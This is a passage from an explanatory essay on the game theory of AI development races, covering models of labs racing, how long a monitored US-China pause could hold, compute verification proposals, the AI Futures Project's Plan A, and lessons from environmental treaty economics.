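The model assumes both firms know the hazard, but in practice each would act on its own estimate. Suppose the true hazard is 0.2, high enough to rule out permanent racing by both. If Alder believes it is 0.08, it values joint racing at 5.6 and joint pacing at 5, so it races. Since the danger depends only on the leading firm, one overconfident company is enough to create it. The model also overstates racing in one respect, because its firms care about a disaster only for the profits they would lose. Directors who also cared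 about everyone else's losses would hold back at a lower hazard.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms' doubts about their rivals. In their model, two firms develop at full speed until they stop for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, neither goes past the point where the hazard outweighs the profit growth from its own progress. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. With the same profits as before, that point comes when the hazard reaches 0.3.

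This breaks down if firms are slow to discover that a rival has stopped. With a hazard of 0.4 and the other numbers unchanged, both firms racing until disaster is an equilibrium if discovery takes more than about 2.2 years on average. Cutting the average delay to one year removes that equilibrium, as long as neither firm doubts the other's rationality. But if each thinks the other might be a type that never stops, both race until disaster in every equilibrium unless each puts the probability that its rival is rational above about 65%. A rational rival that is convinced AI is safe could look just like the type that never stops.

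The chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as they trust each other more. If each thinks its rival is 90% likely to be rational, that chance is at most about 4%. At lower levels of trust, though, faster news of whether a rival has stopped can do harm. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks its rival is only about 8% likely to be rational, but the danger is so great that both could still stop at once. If the average delay before the news arrives falls below about 2.3 years, each would rather keep going and wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay is under about seven months.

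The result also depends on what a pause achieves. Suppose a system, once built, creates a permanent yearly risk $\lambda$ even if nobody develops anything more capable. A firm then stops only when

$$\alpha\ \le\ \frac{\lambda'}{r+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda'$ is how fast further development raises the risk. Take $\alpha=r=0.3$ and $\lambda'=0.15$. With a background risk of 0.1, the right side is 0.375 and the firm stops. With a background risk of 0.3 it is only 0.25, and the firm carries on, because it has less of a future left to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this the "nothing left to lose" effect. It would undermine a pacing agreement that relied on fear after several dangerous systems were already in use.

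### More firms, and safety research that responds

Gan finds that adding competitors makes restraint much harder. Each of $N$ labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research and compares the benefit of finishing a month sooner with the danger this adds. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi .$$

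Here $r$ is a monthly discount rate of 0.25%, $\kappa$ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning the market, and $\pi$ is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The factor $N$ appears because a lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates for everybody. Under a common rule, labs would accept the delay even if it saved only 0.25%.

| Racing labs | Hazard that a month of delay must save | Probability of catastrophe |
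|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 81% |

The table's figures apply when the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on how many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger, the labs may race less hard as their number grows, but in Gan's calculations the total risk still rises.

If one of Gan's labs commits to a much lower research share, its rivals choose lower shares too, though not as low. But each lab then keeps its share for the whole race, so the figures in the table leave out the later responses that Alder and Birch rely on to sustain pacing. *Racing to Ruin* extends its argument for stopping to any number of firms, provided all of them see every stop immediately. With more firms, however, it is more likely that at least one is overconfident or hides what it is doing.

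Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. Each lab's research would advance everyone's systems, so no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Three labs would then slow to the pace a common rule would set, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. But any research that a lab kept to itself would bring back part of the incentive to race, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published.

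Faster safety research has different effects in the two models. For Alder and Birch, raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 0.10 and 0.15 to 0.04 and 0.06. Pacing becomes easier to sustain because firms that move with the threshold give up less growth. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Better safety research seems more useful under an agreement that ties speed to safety progress than where each company decides for itself how to use the extra margin.

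Nobody in either model chooses how much safety research to do. Alder and Birch might both want the threshold to move faster, but each might wait for the other to fund the research.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Earlier models of AI races mostly left out this back-and-forth between rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) analyses teams that decide once how much safety to sacrifice for speed, depending on their research ability, their hostility to one another and what they know. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

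Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) first gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If only one accelerates, the slower country still arrives first with probability $x$, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost $c$ from the added danger. Accelerating alone pays when

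$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c .$$

For example, let $A=100$, $B=20$ and $x=0.3$, so that the left side is 16.

| What a country gets | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 56 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |
| It keeps the baseline pace alone | 34 | 24 |

At a cost of 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. At a cost of 20, neither wants to accelerate if the other holds back, but each still accelerates if it expects the other to.

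The RAND model has no equivalent of the range above 0.15, where mutual racing stops being an equilibrium, because once one country accelerates, both face the full danger and the other can't reduce it by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can reduce the danger by slowing down, even if its rival never does. Their model is closer to the truth if the danger comes mainly from the most advanced system, and the RAND model is closer if it comes mainly from anyone rushing.

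Abraham and colleagues also model repeated rounds, in which the countries choose again each time and AGI has a fixed chance of arriving. Suppose a round without AGI brings each country 5 if both hold back, 4 if both accelerate, and 8 to one that accelerates alone. The shared cost is 10, and any violation makes both accelerate from then on. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, holding back is worth 105 and a violation 91.2, so both countries keep holding back. With a 70% chance, a violation is worth more than holding back, at 64.1 compared with 62.1. If AGI becomes more likely over time, an agreement that works today could fail just before the danger is greatest.

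Some authors expect racing in almost any case. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma in which each values its relative capability above absolute safety, so competition pushes safety to the minimum. That conclusion follows if governments treat defeat by a rival as immediate and loss of control as remote. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) draws on earlier work that calls the race a "trust dilemma", in which each side does best by holding back if it can count on the other to do the same. Its two-state model includes the capability gap because a leading country may pause from a position of strength, while a trailing one is tempted to cut corners.

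Some evidence suggests that the country or company that is behind may be harder to restrain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind. In a simplified version of its game, where players must always develop safely or always unsafely, only unsafe play is an equilibrium if the risk of disaster is below about 52%. Both kinds of play are equilibria between about 52% and 92%, and only safe play is an equilibrium above that. Alder, the leader, can tolerate Birch racing because Birch adds no danger until it catches up. But if a company can cause a catastrophe by cutting corners while it is still behind, the leader's restraint doesn't protect either company.

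## How long can a monitored pause between two countries last?

Alder and Birch can pace each other only while each can see how fast the other is moving. Two governments that agree to stop advancing their AI systems can't count on that, because either could carry on in secret. They can pay for inspections, but these may find nothing until it is too late to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, who also wrote the model of labs racing for a prize, works out when two countries would rather pay for enough monitoring to keep the pause than race. In the main example, they prefer the pause for about a year and a half.

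### Why the time to respond gets shorter

In the example, one country, the leader, is six months ahead of the other, the follower. Both stop capability research and continue safety research. The follower's catch-up time is how long it would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped if it secretly broke the agreement.

At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months, twice as long as the six-month gap suggests. The follower advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. Each month, that knowledge closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, so it helps less as the follower gets closer. Let $a$ be the speed of the follower's own research, $q$ the fraction of the gap that the leader's knowledge closes each month, and $G_0$ the gap when the leader stops. If $a$ is constant, the follower catches up after

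$$\frac{1}{q}\ln\left(1+\frac{qG_0}{a}\right)\ \text{months}.$$

Suppose the leader's knowledge supplies four fifths of the follower's progress at first, so that $qG_0/a=4$. With a six-month gap, $q$ is then about 0.13, and the formula gives 12 months.

In the full model, the follower's research also speeds up during the pause because its computing power quadruples every year. Gan assumes that this quadrupling doubles the speed of research. Catch-up time therefore falls to 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause, although the gap stays the same.

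An inspection routine that works at first can therefore become too slow. If inspectors need ten months to discover a breakout and it starts on the first day, they discover it two months before the follower catches up. If it starts a year later, they discover it about six weeks after the follower has overtaken the leader.

The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The main example sets this restart time at zero. The follower also needs time to respond to a breakout by the leader, and Gan assumes that this window is 12 months.

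### What the two countries stand to gain

Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and equal rivals would split control. As before, complying is worth 2.5, and breaking out is worth 3.2 if the other country doesn't respond in time. If both race, the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 40% and each gets $0.6\times 3-0.8=1.0$. A country that keeps waiting while its rival breaks out ends up with no control and gets $0.8\times 1-0.2=0.6$.

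| What a country gets | The other pauses | The other advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. If both cooperated, each would get a payoff 1.5 higher than if both raced, and they can spend some of that gain on inspections.

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. Inspectors discover a secret programme at a random time, at an average rate of $m$ per month. If they find it within the response window, the other country can restart, which leaves both with the racing payoff of 1.0. Restarting is a believable threat because a country that stayed paused would get only 0.6.

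### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Call the payoffs $C$ for cooperating, $T$ for a successful breakout and $R$ for racing. Inspectors discover a breakout within a window of $w$ months with probability $1-e^{-mw}$. A country complies if

$$C\ \ge\ e^{-mw}\,T+(1-e^{-mw})\,R,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\ \ge\ \frac{\xi}{w},\quad \xi=\ln\frac{T-R}{C-R}.$$

Here $\xi$ measures how tempting a breakout is. In the example it is $\ln(2.2/1.5)=0.383$.

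Each unit of $m$ costs each country $\eta=27$. A country agrees to pay only if cooperation, after that cost, is still worth at least as much as racing:

$$C-\eta m\ \ge\ R,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\ \le\ \frac{C-R}{\eta}=\frac{1.5}{27}=0.0556 .$$

Some level of monitoring satisfies both conditions only if

$$w\ \ge\ \frac{\eta\,\xi}{C-R}=\frac{27\times 0.383}{1.5}=6.89\ \text{months}.$$

Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's window shrinks to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause.

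| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed | Payoff after paying for it | Better than racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

After two years, inspections could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

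At the start, inspectors have only a 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time, but that is enough to deter one because a violator gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it. A government that went ahead anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take $m=\ln(10)/12=0.19$, more than three times the most either country would accept. The pause therefore depends on both governments weighing the odds and payoffs in roughly this way. Each must also expect the other to comply, since racing remains an equilibrium even with enough monitoring to deter a breakout.

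Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration and says that the values placed on survival and control aren't based on evidence. Month 18.9 therefore isn't a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The model also covers decisions at a single review date, without repeated renewals. Governments that expected to renew the pause would have future cooperation to lose, which could make the pause easier to sustain. False alarms, or investment in chips to prepare for a breakout, could make it harder.

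The date also depends on the assumption that overtaking the leader's frozen systems is decisive. If the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited out the planned 36-month pause, the follower would overtake it. But after restarting, the leader would still be first to build systems that surpass human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The assumption therefore holds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it against the leader before then.

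### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would hold 55% of control | 10.8 |
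| The leader would hold 60% of control | 2.9 |
| The leader would hold 45% of control | 25.7 |

If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would hold through month 31.8, the last point at which the model applies. After that, the pause would be scheduled to end before a breakout could succeed. With monitoring at full cost, the speed at which AI would advance without an agreement has little effect on how long the pause holds. If moving from automated engineering to systems that surpass every expert took 36 months instead of 18, the pause would hold until month 19.1.

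Matched safety research helps because the follower otherwise learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, the probability of catastrophe after a completed 36-month pause is 32% lower. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the example, which raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout then becomes less tempting and both countries will spend more on monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.4 months. Checking the safety research could raise the cost of monitoring by up to 27% before the benefit disappeared.

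A payment to the follower would have a similar effect. Suppose the leader credibly promises to pay the follower 0.2 at the end of the pause if it has complied. Cooperation is then worth 2.7 to the follower and 2.3 to the leader. The leader will pay for a little less monitoring, but the follower is so much less tempted to break out that its critical window falls to about 5.4 months, and the pause holds until about month 26. The leader is more tempted to break out itself, but its window is 12 months, so the same monitoring still deters it.

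Unequal stakes shorten the pause if they favour the leader. A follower that would hold only 40% of control is more tempted to break out and less willing to pay for monitoring. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks that China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten China's trade. A larger share could persuade the follower to sign, and in the model it would also make the pause last longer.

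Similar rivals have less time to respond to each other. A follower with more chips relies less on the leader's knowledge, so it slows down less as it catches up. If that knowledge supplies 41% of its initial progress instead of 81%, catching up takes 7.6 months at the start and the pause holds only until month 2.5. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months. The pause then can't start unless monitoring gets cheaper. Halving the cost is enough, because the critical window is then only 3.4 months.

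If the countries are level, a violator is ahead from its first day. What matters then is how large a lead would be decisive. Suppose a secret programme needs $\Delta$ months to build such a lead at the start of the pause. If research capacity is multiplying by a factor $b$ each month, a programme that starts $d$ months into the pause needs

$$\log_b\!\left(1+\frac{b^{\Delta}-1}{b^{d}}\right)\ \text{months}.$$

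With the other numbers unchanged, the pause never holds if $\Delta$ is 6 months, holds until month 12.4 if $\Delta$ is 12 months, and holds until month 22.8 if $\Delta$ is 18 months. The same calculation applies to breakouts by the leader in the main example. If the leader's window also starts at 12 months and shrinks as its computing power grows, the pause ends in month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

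### When a pause can't be stable from the start

The example assumes milder dangers than the scenario on which Gan based it. In that scenario, racing from the start carries an 80% probability of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause. The greater danger removes the threat that the leader will restart development, even though it would seem to make the pause easier to sustain. A leader that catches the follower cheating could restart and recover half the control, which is worth 2. With at most a 20% chance of surviving the race, the leader can expect only 0.4 from this, while developing lowers its payoff by 0.6 more than waiting does. The leader would therefore rather keep waiting, and because the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring can deter it from cheating.

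Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart one becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, the pause then holds until month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the countries would need some punishment other than a race.

A lower risk wouldn't make the pause last long either. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk with only the leading country doing it, a race between both would carry 28%. The threat to restart would be credible from the first day, but the countries would gain less by pausing. The pause would hold only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

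### What inspectors would have to establish

In the model, inspectors never raise a false alarm and both governments believe the inspectors' reports. Real inspectors would have to show that declared data centres follow the rules and that no undeclared ones exist. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026.

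*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, examines how the two countries could turn shared aims into claims concrete enough to check. It treats verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary. Some of these methods are closer to ready than others, and the two countries still have to find arrangements that both would accept.

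People disagree about how much inspectors could do today. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked alongside data-centre staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) says he is not an expert but thinks a treaty signed now would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools for checking what they compute aren't ready.

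The two views are compatible, but a shutdown would raise the cost of pausing. In the main example, raising that cost from 0.2 to 0.5 lengthens the critical window to 13.6 months, so the pause can't start. However, inspectors can check that a data centre is off more easily than they can check what it is computing. If this cut the cost of monitoring by an eighth, the pause could start.

Automated records could keep costs down while data centres stay open. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record a data centre's network traffic. The operator commits to its records in advance, and the verifier checks a random sample of them on computers with no outside connection. Because the operator doesn't know which records the verifier will choose, it has a reason to keep them all accurate.

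In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie propose building the checks into AI chips. A processor attached to each chip could prove what the chip has done and restrict what it will do. Countries could use these processors only for verification and respond to violations themselves, or they could load rules for the chips to enforce. Aarne and Petrie argue that both kinds of agreement could be stable under reasonable assumptions, although their analysis uses simple payoffs and yes-or-no choices. For verification-only agreements, their argument resembles Gan's, since they assume that countries can deter detectable attacks by retaliating.

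In one example, testers at the factory thoroughly examine one in every thousand finished devices, which gives them a 63% chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter a breakout, and a country would face that risk with about 383 compromised devices. Training a frontier model in secret would take far more devices than that. But copying a powerful model out of a secure data centre might take only one compromised device, which this test would almost certainly miss.

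Both countries must also trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a rival could fear that a chip had been weakened in a similar way. One remedy is to fit two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Another is for each bloc to build the protective casing around the other's chips. Neither remedy helps with older chips that lack the security hardware, so an agreement would have to register and manage those separately.

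### When inspection is itself a threat

The discussion so far has covered only the money and other resources that monitoring requires. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is often that the transparency needed to assure a rival of a country's compliance can also threaten that country's security. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret training run might also learn how a military uses AI, for instance, or where its data centres are vulnerable.

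Gan notes that the model leaves out this security cost. If it grows with the amount of monitoring, it can be added to $\eta$. Adding a security cost of 7 to the original 27 would end the pause just before month 12 instead of in month 18.9. A security cost above 20 would prevent the pause from starting. Cheaper inspections wouldn't necessarily help, because they may still reveal a great deal.

Transparency can also shorten the response window if inspections spread the leader's research methods and help the follower catch up sooner. In Gan's model, protecting the leader's algorithms well enough to halve the rate at which its knowledge spreads lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The countries therefore need methods that reveal little beyond whether a rule has been broken. Checking sampled records on isolated computers is one attempt at this. Mathematical proofs that confirm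 a claim without revealing the underlying data might eventually be better, but in the proposal for network recording, they are a fallback until they mature.

### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to secrecy. Companies would publish all their research on developing AI, partly so that governments could see what was happening. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's account of the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to the project's announcement of *AI 2040*, it would arrive in 2030 without decisive action. In Gan's description of the plan, frontier systems stop at the level of top human experts in 2035 and advance again in 2040.

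Under the verification plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones and put them in data centres that each side can audit. The supply is easier to control because few companies design or manufacture advanced AI chips.

Five years is more than three times as long as the pause holds in Gan's main example. But computing power quadruples every year in that example, and Plan A's would grow more slowly during those five years. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes the project's figures for 2034 to 2040, which amount to growth of between 26% and 100% a year.

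Since Plan A brings the countries closer together, the formula for equal rivals fits it better than the one for a leader and a follower. Suppose that at the start of the pause a secret programme would need 12 months to build a decisive lead, and that the other numbers are the same as in Gan's example. The pause would then hold for almost exactly five years with 26% growth a year, about 32 months with 58%, and 22 months with 100%.

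Forethought expects the response window to be much shorter than this. The AI Futures Project estimates that with ten times the computing power, a runaway process of AI improving AI would go about five times as fast. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so a process that would once have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A violator could also immediately adopt published algorithms that the agreement forbids companies to use, which adds to the danger. With a two-week window, monitoring in Gan's model would have to cost about 7% of the original amount for the pause to hold.

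Plan A relies on a harsher threat, which the project calls mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought describes it, American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would work only while China kept sending them encrypted messages. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, under the same arrangement with the United States. If one country broke the deal, the other could destroy its computing power.

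Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own, along with many of its chip factories and robots, and weaken its position in any later race. Under the plan, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both were left with the chips they keep in storage. Restarting is a believable response in Gan's main example because racing is better than waiting. Destroying the data centres would have to be better for China than racing, so its leaders would have to remain convinced that a race would be disastrous, and even a few days' hesitation could be too long.

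Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. It also suggests pausing the growth of computing power and improving AI slowly through software instead. In Gan's model, this would keep the pause from running out of time, because a later breakout would have no more chips than an earlier one. But new software can leak to secret projects much more easily than chips can. In a discussion of *additional research for plan a*, a reply defending the plan gives this as the reason for scaling computing power while restricting algorithms. Forethought would still begin with software, because countries could add chips later if that went badly but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had.

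Friedman reports that the project's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. This risk is part of the project's case for developing more capable systems early in the deal. In a passage quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the project says that Plan S, an alternative without that early development, could collapse into another race within about a decade even if it were implemented well. If the deal is likely to fail eventually, the project would rather have used the time to build systems that can help with safety research. But a country that broke the deal could also use those systems and the chips that run them.

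## What have treaties done about members that grow at different speeds?

Plan A would be a new kind of treaty, but governments have long made agreements that nobody could force them to keep. The naval treaty of 1922 fixed how many tons of battleships each great power could own, and twelve years later Japan gave notice to end it. Members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, have changed its terms repeatedly, and every country now belongs to it. Economists have worked out much of the theory of such treaties by studying pollution, where each country benefits from other countries' cuts but has to pay for its own.

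### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found in two different models that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, works through a simple version. Suppose each unit of pollution that a country cuts is worth 1 to every other country. Cutting $x$ units costs the country itself $x^2/2$, net of its own benefit. If a treaty has $m$ members and they do what is best for the group, each cuts $m-1$ units and ends up with $(m-1)^2/2$. If one leaves, it pays nothing, and the others cut $m-2$ units each. Staying is therefore at least as good as leaving only if

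$$\frac{(m-1)^2}{2}\ \ge\ (m-1)(m-2),\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\le 3 .$$

In a treaty with ten members, staying is worth 40.5 to a member and leaving is worth 72. If one member leaves, the other nine each cut 8 units instead of 9. The leaver loses 9 from their smaller cuts but saves 40.5 by making none itself.

A treaty can attract more members by requiring smaller cuts. Suppose members weight one another's benefits by $w < 1$ when they set their cuts, so each cuts only $w(m-1)$ units. The treaty can then have up to $1+2/w$ members.

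| Weight on other members' benefits | Largest membership | Cut by each member | Worth to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 2 | 18 |

The shallower treaties do better here because they have more members, each of whom still cuts 2 units. Harstad uses this to explain why governments moved from the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which bound 37 countries to cut their emissions, to the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which nearly every country sets its own target. But once everyone who matters has joined, asking for less only weakens the treaty. If only five countries matter, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces what each gets from 6 to 2.9. Few companies and countries can build frontier AI, so there is less to gain from making an AI agreement shallow.

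The limit of three also assumes that when one country leaves, it expects the others to stay. But if one country leaves a treaty of five, the remaining four are too many to be stable, and another will leave. The first country would then get 6, compared with 8 if it had stayed, so a country that thinks ahead stays. By the same reasoning, treaties of 8, 13 or 20 members can hold. An AI developer that expects its departure to start a general race has a similar reason to stay.

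Harsh punishments are a less reliable way to keep members in, because the punishers may prefer to cancel them, as Alder and Birch would. Barrett (*International Cooperation and the International Commons*, 1999) argues that, for this reason, full cooperation among three or more countries may be impossible no matter how patient they are. Cooperation is often hardest to achieve when it would bring the largest gains, because deterring a violation then takes the largest punishment.

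Barrett and Harstad disagree about whether cheating adds to the problem. Barrett argues that a treaty strong enough to stop members from leaving will also stop them from cheating, because a cheat would at most want to behave like a non-member. Harstad replies that the other members reduce their cuts when a country leaves openly, but if it cheats, they keep cutting as promised until they find out. In the ten-member treaty, a cheat gets 81 a year until it is caught, compared with 72 for a country that leaves openly. Harstad's argument fits AI better, because a secret training programme may go unnoticed for months.

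Shallow terms also help prevent cheating. If the others notice cheating after one period and then stop cooperating for good, members keep to the deepest cuts only if their discount factor is at least 0.5. With a weight of 0.2, a discount factor of 0.1 is enough.

### Investing so that compliance is cheap

Countries too impatient for deep cuts in pollution can also change how much they would gain by cheating. *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Harstad, Lancia and Russo, 2019) models countries that invest in technology in each period before deciding how much to pollute. If one country violates the agreement, the others see it only when the period is over, and cooperation then ends.

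Suppose a country gets 10 a year under the treaty and would get 4 without it. Its discount factor is 0.6, so losing the treaty from next year on would cost it $0.6\times 6/0.4=9$. If polluting more this year would bring in an extra 10, it cheats. Now suppose the treaty makes it build more wind farms than it would otherwise want, at a net cost of 0.4 a year. With plenty of wind power, it has less use for coal, so cheating would bring in only 8. Losing the treaty would now cost it $0.6\times 5.6/0.4=8.4$, so it complies. The extra wind farms are wasteful in themselves, but they preserve a treaty worth much more.

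Harstad and colleagues show that the best treaty in such cases requires countries to invest more in clean technology than would otherwise be best, and less in "brown" technology, such as drilling equipment, which makes polluting more profitable. The treaty should also hold down spending on adaptation, because a country with good sea walls suffers less from its own pollution and so has less reason to limit it. The less patient the countries are, the further their investments must be from what would otherwise be best.

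These requirements are strictest for the most reluctant members, such as countries that pollution harms least or that find clean technology most expensive. This seems to conflict with the usual advice to give reluctant countries easier terms, but both can be right, because a country may gain a lot from a treaty overall and still be tempted to cheat in a given year. The treaty can then require it to give up some of that gain to reduce the temptation. More willing countries can also help by sharing clean technology with the reluctant ones. Among similar countries, though, sharing can backfire, because each may wait for the others to invest.

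In an AI agreement, idle chips and unfinished data centres would be the brown technology, because their owner could use them to break out. The agreement should therefore limit them more tightly for the party most tempted to do so. It could pay B more as B grows and also require B to keep less spare computing power than A. Cheaper ways of making approved systems useful would correspond to wind farms. Measures that protect only one country from an AI disaster would resemble sea walls, although few people would want a treaty to forbid them.

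Climate policy offers weak evidence that countries comply better when they commit to technology targets as well as emissions limits. Under Kyoto, Canada was free to invest heavily in extracting oil from tar sands. By 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008). Canada withdrew in 2011. The European Union set targets for renewable energy as well as emissions, and largely complied. But as Harstad and colleagues acknowledge, the EU also has institutions that can enforce its members' commitments, so the renewable energy targets may not be the reason it complied.

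In *Policies and Instruments for Self-Enforcing Treaties* (2020), the same economists, Harstad, Lancia and Russo, later found a case in which countries should invest less in clean technology. Countries in this model can choose any level of pollution instead of only high or low. If clean technology is cheap, they all build a lot of it. A country with abundant clean energy gains little by burning more coal, even after another country has broken the treaty, so its threat to retaliate is too weak to deter anyone. The treaty therefore has to limit clean investment to keep the threat credible, and a country that invests more than the limit can face punishment for "cooperating too much".

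*Prices vs. Quantities for Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Harstad, Lancia and Russo, 2021) calculates how much weight countries must give to future payoffs, their discount factor, for full cooperation to hold. Let $k$ measure the cost of clean technology and $b$ the cost of using less energy. The discount factor must be at least $k/(b+2k)$ to stop countries from polluting too much, and at least $(b-k)/2b$ to stop them from investing too little.

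| Cost of clean technology relative to using less energy | Discount factor needed to limit pollution | Discount factor needed to maintain investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

When the relative cost is below 0.5, investment becomes the weak point. Taxes and subsidies can avoid this problem. If one country cuts its subsidies in breach of the treaty, firms elsewhere expect cooperation to end and immediately invest less, which makes retaliation stronger. Firms can't respond this way under fixed investment quotas. But firms may misread what another country is doing, and a false alarm does more damage under taxes and subsidies than under quotas.

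An AI pause involves a similar trade-off. Dismantling spare data centres makes it harder for one party to break out of the pause, but also harder for the others to respond. In Gan's model, the pause is shorter if the leader needs time to restart. An inspected reserve of chips might serve both purposes, because its owner could restart quickly but not secretly.

Weak punishments have the opposite effect in the original model, where pollution is either high or low. In an earlier version of the 2019 paper, Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2015) found that if countries can renegotiate a punishment, the treaty must distort their investments even more to keep them from cheating.

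### How long should a treaty last?

A treaty with an expiry date also affects what countries do before the next round of talks. A country that already has plenty of wind farms can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it for deeper cuts. If countries expect this, they invest less as the talks approach. Economists call this the hold-up problem. An AI developer might likewise put off safety research if it expected success to lead to stricter limits.

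The hold-up problem reduces investment under short treaties, but *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012; final version 2016) shows how it can encourage countries to join. In the paper's model, a treaty limits emissions but not investment. If every expected member joins, they sign a long treaty and invest with confidence. If one country stays out, the others sign a short treaty and wait for it to join. Investment falls in the meantime and everyone pollutes more, which also harms the country that stayed out. That country therefore prefers to join at the start, so the short treaty is never signed.

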